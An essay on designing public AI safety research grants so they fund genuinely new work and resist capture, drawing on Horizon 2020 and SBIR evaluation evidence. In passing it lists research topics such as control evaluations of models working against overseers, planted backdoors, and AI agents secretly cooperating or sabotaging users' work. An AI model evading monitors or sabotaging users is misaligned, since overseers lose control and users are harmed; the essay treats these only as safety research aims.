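# Public Grants for AI Safety Research: How to Design Them to Buy New Work and Resist Capture

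## What public AI safety grants pay for and how they can fail

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Governments have started to fund it with grants, which pay a university, nonprofit or firm for an agreed piece of work and do not have to be repaid. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced the first 60 awards in a competition called the Alignment Project. Canada has run smaller competitions since 2025, and other governments fund the field through wider research programmes.

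Much of what can go wrong with a public AI safety grant programme follows from applicants knowing more than the funder. Applicants know what they would do without the money, and the funder does not. They also have a better idea of how much of a proposal concerns safety and how much is ordinary engineering relabelled as safety work.

### What the research looks like

Much of the work concerns *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants to the Alignment Project two questions to choose between: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to build systems that do not attempt them.

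Control evaluations fall under the first question. Researchers surround an AI model with restrictions and monitors, then test whether a model working against its overseers could get past these safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, marked control evaluations as a favourite topic in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It especially wanted evaluations of oversight methods such as AI debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. It also wanted blunter stress tests, in which researchers train a hidden bad behaviour (a "backdoor") into a model and check whether the usual safety methods catch or remove it.

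UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible. The same round also funded work that needs no laboratory, including a grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study, among other things, what changes when a designer can decide what an AI system remembers and forgets.

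### Why companies may pay for too little of it

The usual case for public research funding goes back to the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who argued around 1960 that a firm pays the whole cost of its research but keeps only part of the benefit, because others can use what it learns. Suppose a better test for hidden behaviour costs an AI company £1 million to develop. It saves the company £600,000 in avoided failures and is worth another £3 million to the public and to rivals who copy it. Developing the test would bring society a net gain of £2.6 million but lose the company £400,000, so the company doesn't develop it.

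ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a public funder of high-risk research), applies the same reasoning to computer security. ARIA describes a robust defence against purely software-based attacks as a global public good worth a trillion pounds a year or more. That estimate is generous because ARIA multiplies the estimated worldwide cost of cyberattacks by the 30–40% of attacks that don't involve tricking people or suppliers, and in effect assumes that the defence stops all of them. Even so, a company that built one provably secure component could charge for only a small fraction of its value to everyone else.

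Safety research can also turn up bad news for the company that pays for it. A developer that looks hard for dangerous behaviour in a new model may find some, and must then either delay the product or release it knowing about the problem. A competitor that did not look does not have to make that choice.

Companies still invest in some kinds of safety. They have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions and to avoid public embarrassments, and they employ safety teams. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, described the company's funding for the Alignment Project as a complement to its internal alignment work and argued that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. The shortage is therefore likely to be worst where most of the benefit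 goes to outsiders or where a result could delay a launch, and mild or absent where safety helps sell products. Public money spent on that last kind of work may produce something useful, but the spillover argument does not justify it.

### The public schemes in late 2026

The Alignment Project is the best documented of the current schemes. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million by February 2026. The partners include other governments' institutes, philanthropies and several AI companies. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals.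 Sixty projects across eight countries won funding, about one for every thirteen applicants.

In February the UK government said that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. Funders may therefore not get a later round in which to correct the mistakes of the first.

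AISI has two smaller schemes, described in UK AISI's *Grants*. The Systemic Safety Grants, the first scheme it delivered, support 20 projects on the risks of AI spreading through financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The Challenge Fund, open since March 2025 to universities and nonprofits in any country, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, such as making safeguards harder to bypass. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October for testing and research, but does not specify how much will go to grants.

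ARIA runs a larger and more unusual programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally meant it to fund AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials, and planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency has cancelled that part and now invites proposals, on a rolling basis, from teams that write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. It explains that frontier AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and that this disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay off the open market. Few research funders have to change a programme's purpose after two years because the technology advanced faster than expected, but designers of AI safety schemes should expect to.

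In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR awards grants on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The 2025 grants totalled C$2.4 million for 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Most of the awards are small. Ten were one-year grants of C$100,000, each enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In March 2026, eight projects in the social sciences and humanities shared just over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Four more Canadian teams joined the Alignment Project with CIFAR funding (Brooks, February 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

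A new federal AI strategy then set aside C$50 million for the institute in June (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Yoon (2026) in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* That commitment to one organisation is more than a hundred times the total the Canadian programme awarded in 2025.

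The European Union and the United States rely more on general research funding. The EU supports work on trustworthy and robust AI through calls for proposals in Horizon Europe, its main research programme, where safety competes with many other subjects. The US National Science Foundation opened a dedicated programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023, with Open Philanthropy sharing the cost.

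### The private money beside them

Philanthropic funding for AI safety research is growing quickly alongside public grants. When the Alignment Project began, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The British government's initial £15 million was therefore more than the area's biggest philanthropic funder had spent in a year. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for roughly $40 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* records an award to this one new alignment nonprofit that is about four times the size of the Alignment Project. Of that sum, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

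AI companies also fund outsiders directly, usually on a smaller scale and sometimes in kind. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download.

| Funder and scheme | Total | Size of each award | Awards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and partners, Alignment Project | over £27m | £50,000 to £1m | 60 | UK AISI |
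| ARIA, cybersecurity call | £20m | about £2.5m to £3.5m for teams that build software | 3 to 6, plus one team that attacks the results | ARIA |
| Canada, first Catalyst Grants | C$1m | C$100,000 | 10 | Brooks |
| Canada, share of the Alignment Project | C$1m | up to C$165,000 a year | 4 | Brooks |
| Canada and Germany, LawZero | up to C$300m | the whole sum | 1 | LawZero |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | about $40m | $50,000 to $5m | no fixed number | Open Philanthropy |
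| Coefficient Giving, Resolution | $160m | the whole sum | 1 | Resolution |

Speed matters as well as size. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to awards. The six-week grant is only one case, and a funder dealing with one organisation can move faster than one reading 800 applications. But a strong team that applies to both private and public funders may well have private money by the time the public panel meets.

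### Three ways to waste a grant

**Paying for what would happen anyway.** *Additionality* is the research that would not have happened without the grant. *Deadweight* is the share of grant money that pays for work the recipient would have done anyway. For example, a philanthropist might offer to fund two researchers on a monitoring project at a university laboratory. The laboratory then wins a £500,000 public grant for the same project and persuades the philanthropist to let it spend the original money on something else. The public funder lists the monitoring research among its achievements, but its grant in effect paid for whatever the laboratory did with the philanthropist's money, which might be another safety project or the refurbishment of a seminar room.

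AISI tries to prevent this in the Challenge Fund by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The requirement is sensible but weak, because applicants have no reason to admit that their work would go ahead anyway. Even when everyone is candid, it can be hard to judge whether a grant pays for new work. LawZero, for example, won its Alignment Project grant in February 2026 and the far larger Canadian and German commitment seven months later. The award list doesn't show whether the British grant helped to establish the work that the two governments then backed, or whether LawZero would by now be doing all of it with their money.

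Grants can fail by paying for **relabelled work**, which is routine, commercial or already planned work described in the funder's terms so that it qualifies. For instance, a software company that already planned to reduce its chatbot's factual errors for paying customers might submit the same plan as research on "truthful AI".

Honest proposals can also resemble relabelled commercial work. One Alignment Project grant supports the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the outcome of AI training more predictable and so easier to steer towards safe results. Their project will also test whether a change to the model's design can make training converge faster and improve performance, which any AI developer would want for reasons unrelated to safety. That overlap does not make the project relabelled, so reviewers cannot sort proposals by checking whether the work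 has commercial value.

Relabelled work is often deadweight too, because the applicant had already planned it. But a grant might persuade a team to start a new project that makes models more capable and no safer. That grant wouldn't be deadweight, because it changed what the team did, but it still would have failed to buy safety research.

A programme is **captured** when it comes to serve its recipients, co-funders or reviewers instead of its public purpose. Suppose a funder recruits its panel from one school of thought about how to inspect the inside of AI models. The panel scores familiar methods highly, the winners join the next panel, and within a few rounds the programme funds little outside that school. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 call that its research topics were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity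 with". Companies that contribute to public schemes, as several do to the Alignment Project, can also skew what gets funded. A captured programme may still fund new work that is clearly about safety, so it can pass tests for deadweight and relabelling.

### Where the evidence comes from

The AI safety schemes are too young to show which rules prevent these failures. Two much older programmes supply most of the evidence instead.

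The European Union has funded science and technology since 1984 through multi-year research budgets called Framework Programmes. The ninth, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 with more than €90 billion. Much of the money goes to consortia, which are groups of universities, firms and institutes from several countries that apply together. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) dates from 1982, when Congress required the larger federal research agencies to reserve a share of their outside research spending for small firms. A firm normally wins a small Phase I award to test whether an idea is feasible, then competes for a larger Phase II award to develop it.

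Both programmes have made thousands of awards, and both have had to deal with firms whose main business is winning grants, partners who join a bid just to make it eligible, and companies that would have done the research without a grant. Their reviewers also scored the applicants, so economists can compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

SBIR findings may not carry over directly to AI safety grants. SBIR evaluators usually count patents, sales and venture capital, and successful AI safety research may yield none of these. Many applicants for AI safety grants are also academics, who respond to different incentives from small firms. Evidence on how applicants react to a rule, such as a limit on repeat awards or a requirement to find partners, probably carries over better than estimates of how much research spending each pound of grant produces.

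### An example scheme

Later sections use one invented programme, the *example scheme*, for worked calculations. It has £30 million to spend, receives 800 applications, shortlists 100 and makes 60 awards averaging £500,000. These figures are modelled closely on the Alignment Project, where £27 million across 60 projects comes to about £450,000 each. An applicant to the example scheme has a 7.5% chance of winning, which rises to 60% once shortlisted. Every ten percentage points of deadweight cost the scheme £3 million, enough to fund six average projects.

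## Estimating what would happen without the grant

To know what a grant achieved, a funder has to compare the funded work with what the same people would have done without it. Evaluators call this alternative the *counterfactual*. Nobody can measure it directly, but a funder can estimate it before a call opens and use the estimate to decide which applicants to favour.

### Three things a grant can add

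**Input additionality** is the extra research spending that a grant causes. If a university group has money for two researchers who study how to monitor AI agents, and it keeps paying them from that money while using a grant to hire two more, spending on safety research rises by the full value of the grant.

**Output additionality** is the extra results a grant produces. If the larger group develops a method for finding hidden backdoors that nobody else would have developed, the method is additional. If another laboratory was about to publish the same method, the grant added spending but little output.

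**Behavioural additionality** is a change in how or when people do research. The group might replace a safe project on today's chatbots with a riskier one on whether AI agents can secretly cooperate, or start in January instead of waiting a year for another funder.

A grant can have one of the three without the others. Suppose an AI company has set aside £500,000 to test whether its models sabotage users' work, starting in eighteen months. In return for a public grant of £500,000, it starts now and moves its own money to marketing. The grant has no input additionality, because the company spends no more on safety research than it would have done, and in the end no output additionality, because the company publishes the same tests. But the results arrive eighteen months earlier, which could matter a great deal if the models would otherwise be obsolete by the time anyone tested them.

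### A formula for additional spending

A short formula estimates input additionality:

**A = G × [(1 − d) + d × r]**

A is the additional safety research in pounds, G is the grant money, and d is the deadweight share, the share of the grant that replaces money the recipient or its other backers had planned to spend. The share of this freed money that goes to other safety research is r.

Suppose the example scheme spends £30 million, d is 0.46 and r is 0.25. Then £16.2 million pays for new work and £13.8 million pays for work that would have happened anyway. A quarter of the freed £13.8 million, or £3.45 million, goes back into safety, which brings the additional research to about £19.7 million. If d is 0.27 instead, the total is about £23.9 million, and the difference would pay for more than eight average awards.

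Nobody has measured r for AI safety, so 0.25 is an assumption. The value of r matters as much as d, because the formula can be written as A = G × [1 − d × (1 − r)], which means the scheme loses G × d × (1 − r). With d at 0.46, the loss is £13.8 million if recipients put none of the freed money into safety, but only £1.4 million if they put in 90% of it. A nonprofit that does only safety research will probably respend nearly everything on safety, whereas a large company can move the money to product development. Deadweight is therefore most costly in grants to companies, and a funder should estimate d and r separately for each type of applicant.

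### What applicants say they would have done

The best-known values of d come from surveys about Horizon 2020, the EU's €75.6 billion research programme for 2014 to 2020. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2017) reports in its executive summary that 83% of projects would not have gone ahead without support, which implies that d is 0.17.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Evaluation of UK participation in H2020*, which the UK's science department (DSIT) published in December 2025, reports a survey of British applicants by the consultancy Technopolis. Among those who had won funding, 73% believed they would have abandoned the project without it. Among those who had lost, 54% said their project was abandoned. Subtracting these shares from 1 gives the values 0.27 and 0.46 in the worked example.

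Setting d at 0.46 treats every project that went ahead after rejection as complete deadweight, which overstates deadweight. Only about 10% of the unsuccessful applicants said their project went ahead with little or no change. Another 36%, or 136 people, said theirs went ahead in a different form. Of these, 89 reported a delay and 78 a smaller project, and some reported both. A grant would have added something in those cases. If each changed project counts as half deadweight, d is 0.28, close to the value implied by the winners' answers.

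Another 31 of the 136 said that the project went ahead without them, an option the questionnaire described as "No UK involvement". A government that wants research done at home would count that as a loss, but a funder that wants a safety problem solved anywhere in the world should treat the project as one that would have happened anyway. Delays, however, should matter more to a safety funder. A year's delay may do little harm to a project on medieval manuscripts, but an AI safety team may find that the models it planned to study are no longer in use.

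The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) cites several more surveys, whose results vary with the kind of research. In the part of the programme that funded basic science, 53% of unsuccessful applicants said they could not have done the work by other means. In the part for industrial technologies, only 25% of unsuccessful applicants had abandoned their idea, and 70% had submitted it to other funders. Many of those resubmissions presumably failed, so d for such projects is below 0.75. Of the applicants who carried out their project with national money or their own, only one in five could do it as originally planned.

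The table shows what each reading would mean for the example scheme, with r kept at 0.25.

| Evidence used to set d | d | Additional safety research |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2017: 83% of projects would not have gone ahead | 0.17 | £26.2m |
| DSIT, winners: 73% would have abandoned the project | 0.27 | £23.9m |
| DSIT, losers: changed projects count as half deadweight | 0.28 | £23.7m |
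| DSIT, losers: every surviving project counts as deadweight | 0.46 | £19.7m |
| European Commission, industrial technology losers: every idea not abandoned counts as deadweight | 0.75 | £13.1m |

For an AI safety scheme aimed at universities, 0.28 to 0.46 is a reasonable starting range. The figure should be higher for a scheme that funds companies, because the industrial applicants had more alternative sources of funding. These numbers are shares of projects, but the formula needs shares of money, so the surveys overstate d if large projects depend more on the grant than small ones.

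### Why both groups may be wrong

The winners answered a hypothetical question about a project they cared about, and many hope to apply to the successor programme. Both make them more likely to say that the grant was essential. Unsuccessful applicants reported what actually happened, so their answers are better evidence.

DSIT reports that Technopolis emailed 9,321 people as unsuccessful applicants in June 2025 and received only 575 replies, a response rate of 6%. Some of those people were recalling applications they had made a decade earlier. The direction of the error is unclear, because someone who dropped a project long ago might ignore the email, while someone still annoyed about the rejection might be keen to answer. Unsuccessful applicants may also exaggerate the damage done by rejection in the hope of a larger programme next time.

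Using losers' answers to predict what winners would have done has a more serious problem. Reviewers presumably scored the winning proposals higher because they were better, and better proposals find other funders more easily. So d could be higher for winners than the losers' answers suggest. Comparing applicants just above and below the funding line, or awarding grants among them by lottery, reduces this problem.

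DSIT notes that without the grant, researchers would have spent their time on something else, which even an accurate answer about the project leaves out. UK participation in Horizon 2020 declined after the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, so the evaluators tested the programme's effect by comparing British publication counts with those of a weighted mix of comparators. In most fields they found no significant effect on the number of papers, though they advise caution about this result. They also found that papers from Horizon 2020 projects were cited more than papers the same researchers wrote outside the programme. The grants may have changed what researchers worked on, and with whom, more than how much they published, but the papers may also have been cited more because researchers saved their best ideas for the EU's large grants.

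The same thing could happen in AI safety. If a rejected team gives up a project on monitoring and works on another safety problem, the field loses little, but it loses all of the team's work if they move to medical imaging. A funder needs to know which is likely, and can't find out by asking only whether the team would abandon the project.

### Why company results point in different directions

Evaluators can avoid relying on applicants' opinions by comparing what happened to funded and unfunded companies. The European Commission reported in 2024 that participating firms had 20% more employment growth than unsuccessful applicants, and 30% more growth in turnover and assets. The figures come from *The Horizon effect*, in which Mitra and Niakaros studied about 40,000 applicant companies. They used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in winners after a grant with the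 change in unsuccessful applicants over the same period. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants. To make that more plausible, they compared winners only with companies whose rejected proposals had scored well.

Technopolis used a similar method for British companies and found no significant effect on turnover or employment. The sample was small because only 70 of the 2,341 participating companies had enough years of accounts and a close enough match among the unsuccessful applicants. According to DSIT, the 95% range ran from about 15% lower to 14% higher for employment, and from about 25% lower to 14% higher for turnover. Both ranges exclude the Commission's figures, so sample size alone does not explain the disagreement.

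Company size is a more likely reason. The participating companies in the British comparison were on average about 40 years old, and a typical one had some 260 employees. All the participants that the evaluators found in the company database were on average 22 years old, and a typical one had about 30 employees. British participants in the industrial part of the programme received an average of €354,000 per grant, which might pay for one or two people for three years. That could noticeably change a firm of 30 employees but hardly one of 260.

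According to ERA Portal Austria (2023), an information service on European research, the effect Mitra and Niakaros found came from companies in information and communication and in professional, scientific and technical services, while other sectors showed no significant effect. Unsuccessful British companies may also have found national grants, in which case the evaluators were comparing EU money with other public money rather than with no grant.

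Timing probably doesn't explain the difference. The Commission's figures count from a company's first grant, when the money itself is paying for staff, while the main British estimate counts from the end of the project. But Technopolis repeated the British analysis from the project's start date and still found no effect.

Other estimates fall in between. The European Commission cites an analysis of small and medium-sized firms that found 4% more employment, 10% more turnover and no gain in productivity. For the preceding EU programme (2007–2013), *The Impact of EU Grants for Research and Innovation on Firms' Performance* (Kátay, Mosberger and Tucci) found about 18% higher sales and labour productivity but no significant effect on employment. IEP Bocconi (2025), a policy institute in Milan, argues that about €100 billion of EU research money since 2014 "seems to have had little impact" and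 that much of it went to a few big corporations with modest growth.

None of these results gives a value for d. A company could use a grant for a project it had already planned, spend the freed money on a sales team and grow by 30%. Another could do valuable safety research that nobody would otherwise have done and earn nothing from it. An AI safety funder should therefore give company growth little weight.

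### What reviews say about crowding out

*Crowding out* occurs when public money replaces private money instead of adding to it. Co-funding figures alone cannot rule it out. The European Commission reports that Horizon 2020 participants contributed €0.23 of their own money for every euro of grant, and that companies contributed €0.57. But the programme paid only part of some participants' costs, and companies might have spent their share on the same research without the grant.

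Economists have tried to estimate what firms would spend on research without a subsidy by comparing subsidised and unsubsidised firms. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole (2000), in *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results and found that about a third indicated crowding out, in which public money replaces private spending. It appeared in 9 of 19 studies of firms and laboratories, but in only 2 of 14 studies of whole industries or countries. They thought the evidence was too mixed for a firm conclusion.

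Later reviews are more favourable to subsidies. Bettina Becker (2015), in *Public R&D policies and private R&D investment*, concluded that newer studies usually find that subsidies stimulate private research, especially in small firms that struggle to raise money elsewhere. Christos Dimos and Geoff Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish striking results. They rejected crowding out, in which firms cut their own research spending when they receive a subsidy, but found no evidence that subsidies raise that spending substantially on average. A 2022 meta-analysis by Dimos, Pugh and colleagues compared subsidies with tax credits and found that both add to private research on average.

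This is reassuring for a government that wants more research of any kind, but less so for one that wants safety research. Suppose a company receives £500,000 for alignment work it had already planned and moves its own £500,000 to making its next model more capable. Its total research spending rises by the full grant, so a standard study would find no crowding out, but the amount of safety research hasn't changed. In the formula, d is 1 and r is 0. The reviews suggest that freed money often stays in research, but they don't show how much stays in safety.

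Studies of whole regions or countries can detect benefits that spread beyond the grant recipients. In *University as catalyst of public R&D expenditures*, Iossa and Barabuffi (2026) found that EU research funding raised patenting across 1,166 European regions between 2007 and 2020. But a region can also gain patents by attracting researchers from elsewhere, and a country's research spending can rise because research has become more expensive.

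### When the money raises pay instead

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee argued that a sudden increase in government research spending raises scientists' salaries, so the amount of research grows by less than the spending. Most research spending is pay, and training a scientist takes years, so employers compete for the same people. Companies that received no grant must also pay their staff more, and may do less research than before. Using US data, Goolsbee estimated that ignoring the effect on pay could make research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it is.

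Applying that correction in full to the example scheme would reduce £19.7 million of additional spending to between £13.1 million and £15.1 million of additional work.

The economic models that the European Commission used to evaluate Horizon 2020 give different estimates of how strong such effects are. In one, the grants help research-intensive companies use higher pay to attract skilled people from other work, adding up to 100,000 research jobs. In another, total employment grows slightly, but the gain disappears as real wages rise.

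In AI safety, Goolsbee's argument probably applies to experienced research leaders. There are few of them, AI companies want to hire the same people, and governments and philanthropists are both raising their spending. The Canadian and German commitment to LawZero and the $160 million award to Resolution both date from the past year or so. A university that uses its grant to hire a senior researcher from a safety nonprofit has moved safety research from the nonprofit to the university.

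This argument holds less well for people who could enter the field. The Alignment Project drew hundreds of applications, though that number does not show how many came from capable teams. Its winners include the economists Bergemann and Morris. If researchers like these would otherwise have worked on something else, their time is an addition to safety research. University pay scales also limit how much a grant can raise salaries, and money spent on computing does not raise pay. A single £30 million scheme is probably too small to change salaries across the field, but several large funders acting together could do so. Nobody has yet measured the effect on safety researchers' pay.

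### What to ask before the call opens

The funder can start with confidential interviews of likely applicants. Before the call opens, nobody has an application at stake, so candid answers cost little. Questions about facts and documents are more useful than asking whether the grant is necessary:

- **Which other funders have you approached for this work, and when will they decide?** This gives a first estimate of d.
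- **What will the team do if you don't get the money?** The answer should distinguish between the same project, a smaller or later one, other safety research and work outside safety.
- **Is the project already in an approved budget or research plan?** A dated company document is harder to adjust than an opinion.
- **Who will do the work, and what are they doing now?** Someone who moves from another field adds more safety research than someone who moves from another safety team.
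- **If another funder has already paid for part of this, what will happen to that money?** This helps to estimate r.
- **What would you do with half the amount?** If the applicant would do nearly the same work, the second half of the grant buys little.

Other funders can check some of these answers and supply information that applicants lack:

- **Did you run out of money or out of good proposals in your last round?** If good proposals ran out, more grant money may mainly raise pay.
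- **Which proposals did you reject that you would have funded with a larger budget?** These are the likeliest to be additional.
- **If we fund a project that you already support, will you withdraw, and where will your money go?** A philanthropist who moves it to another safety project makes the deadweight nearly harmless.
- **What do you expect to announce before we make our awards?** With applicants' consent, funders could also exchange lists of pending applications.

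The answers go out of date quickly, because a private funder can decide within weeks. The public funder should therefore ask shortlisted applicants again, just before the final decision, what other funding they have received. If 20 of the example scheme's 100 shortlisted applicants have found full funding elsewhere by then, the funder can still choose from the other 80.

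## Planning the test of the scheme before the call opens

Interviews and surveys let a funder estimate deadweight before it spends anything. To find out later what the grants changed, the funder needs a *comparison group* of similar applicants or projects that did not get a grant. Their later work shows roughly what the winners would have done without one.

A funder that waits until an evaluator arrives to plan the test usually finds that the necessary records are gone. The panel kept its final list but not each reviewer's scores. The losing applicants have changed jobs and, because they never signed a grant agreement, have no obligation to answer a survey. The funder may not even have permission to contact them for research, a problem noted in Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), which the UK's main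 research funder commissioned. The economist Adam Jaffe had already proposed a remedy in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes* (2002). He advised funders either to award some grants at random or to record their rankings and share them with researchers, which is easy to arrange before a call opens but impossible afterwards.

### Comparing winners with their past or with outsiders

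The simplest design compares winners before and after the grant. Suppose the example scheme's 60 teams published 90 safety papers in the two years before their awards and 180 in the two years after. The grants caused all 90 extra papers only if the teams' output would otherwise have stayed level. That is a poor assumption in AI safety, because money and people are also entering the field from elsewhere. Researchers also tend to apply when they have a promising idea, which might have led to papers anyway.

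Matching winners with people who did not apply controls for growth across the whole field. For each winner, the evaluator finds a non-applicant with a similar specialism, seniority and publication record, then compares what the two go on to do. The design assumes that the evaluator has matched on everything that affects both winning and later success, but no database records ambition or the quality of an unpublished idea. Non-applicants may also have stayed out because they already had money, which makes the grants look less effective than they were, or because they had no interest in safety, which makes the grants look more effective.

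### Why two economists disagreed about SBIR

In the 1990s two economists studied the SBIR programme and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Lerner (1996), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared 541 firms that won Phase II awards of about half a million dollars in the programme's first three rounds with 594 other firms. He chose 300 of the comparison firms from a directory of high-technology companies, matching each to a winner in the same industry with the closest number of employees. The other 294 had won only the much smaller Phase I award. Between 1985 and 1995 the average Phase II winner added 26 employees and $5 million in sales, while the average comparison firm added 5 employees and $2 million in sales.

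The winners might have been better firms to begin with, and Lerner used the Phase I group to check. Only 12% of applicants won a Phase I award, so if officials were good at spotting strong firms, this group should have outgrown the firms from the directory. It barely did, adding 6.2 employees against 4.2. This doesn't rule out selection at Phase II, where only half of applicants won and officials may have picked better because they had Phase I results.

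The two groups also differed from the start. In 1985, 35% of the winners were in California or Massachusetts, compared with 26% of the matched firms, and slightly more of the winners already had venture capital. Lerner adjusted for venture backing and local venture activity, and found that the awards were associated with faster growth only in postal districts where venture capitalists were already investing. He acknowledged that selection could still explain the result.

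Scott Wallsten, in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000), asked instead whether the awards increased firms' own research spending. A simple regression cannot answer this, because firms that do a lot of research may win more awards. Wallsten therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes a firm's chance of an award but has no other effect on the firm. The variable was the SBIR budget of the agencies each firm could apply to. Agencies have to spend that budget, so a larger one means more awards regardless of the applicants' quality.

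Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the results for 513 firms. The simple regression linked awards to higher employment, but the link vanished when he used the agency budgets. He had research spending data for only 81 firms, because only companies listed on a stock exchange must publish it. Each award, worth about $500,000, was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending, which he interpreted as dollar-for-dollar crowding out. The estimate is imprecise, since his published statistics are compatible with any fall between about $80,000 and $980,000. It would also be wrong if firms served by the agencies with the largest budgets were cutting research for some other reason.

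Lerner and Wallsten could both be right, because they measured different things in different firms. Lerner counted jobs and sales after ten years, and only 2% of the early awardees were listed companies when they won their first award. Wallsten's spending result comes entirely from listed companies, which can raise money more easily and so need a grant less. Lerner and Kegler add in *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program* that a small firm built around one scientist often cannot speed up by hiring, so it may sensibly use an award to make its own cash last longer. Its spending falls in the year Wallsten looked at, but the firm survives to do more research later. However, the faster growth Lerner found does not show that any extra research took place.

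Neither study used reviewers' scores, which would have shown which losing firms most resembled the winners. Wallsten asked agencies to randomise a small part of their awards or, failing that, to publish details of the proposals that nearly won. The economist Sabrina Howell later obtained the Department of Energy's rankings. She found strong effects from the small first awards and almost none from the larger second ones, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

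### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Howell used *regression discontinuity*, which estimates a grant's effect by comparing applicants just above the funding line with *near misses* just below it. If a panel funds 60 proposals, the 58th and the 63rd are probably of similar quality, so a large gap in the two teams' later results is likely to come from the money. The evaluator plots later results against rank and looks for a jump at the funding line.

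Frontier Economics describes a study of this kind in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, which gave research grants to firms that scored at least 75 out of 100. Among 612 applicants, those just above the threshold later filed more patents than those just below it, and the effect was larger for smaller firms.

The design assumes that applicants near the line differ only in whether they got the money. Reviewers can break that assumption if they know where the line will fall and push a favourite over it. For this reason, Lee and Lemieux (2009), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, treat precise control over scores as the main threat. A well-meaning funder can also break the assumption by passing the near misses to a philanthropist who funds them, because the evaluator would then be comparing two kinds of grant instead of funded and unfunded applicants.

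Moderation boards like the Alignment Project's cause a more common problem, because they may skip the proposal ranked 55th if it duplicates the one ranked 12th. The funder can still use the method if it keeps the scores from before the board met and records the reason for every change. The evaluator then treats a score above the funding line as raising the chance of an award rather than guaranteeing one.

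Even if the test works as planned, its estimate applies only to projects near the funding line. It helps in deciding whether to make the next call larger or smaller, but it is of little use for judging the top ten proposals, which other funders may have been keen to support.

Scores also improve matching, because the evaluator can pair winners with losers whose proposals reviewers rated equally. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) used this method on 20,476 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Winners published about one more peer-reviewed article a year than their matched losers in each of the three years after funding. They also posted more preprints (papers released before peer review), the form in which much AI safety research first appears. The matching was possible only because the foundation had kept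 the scores of rejected proposals since 2005.

### Drawing lots

A *partial lottery* gives the cleanest comparison between funded and unfunded proposals, because chance alone decides which of the middle-ranked ones get funded. The funder pays for the clearly best proposals, rejects the weakest, and draws lots among the rest, which reviewers cannot reliably rank. The example scheme could fund the top 40 of its 100 shortlisted proposals, reject the bottom 20, and draw 20 winners from the 40 in between.

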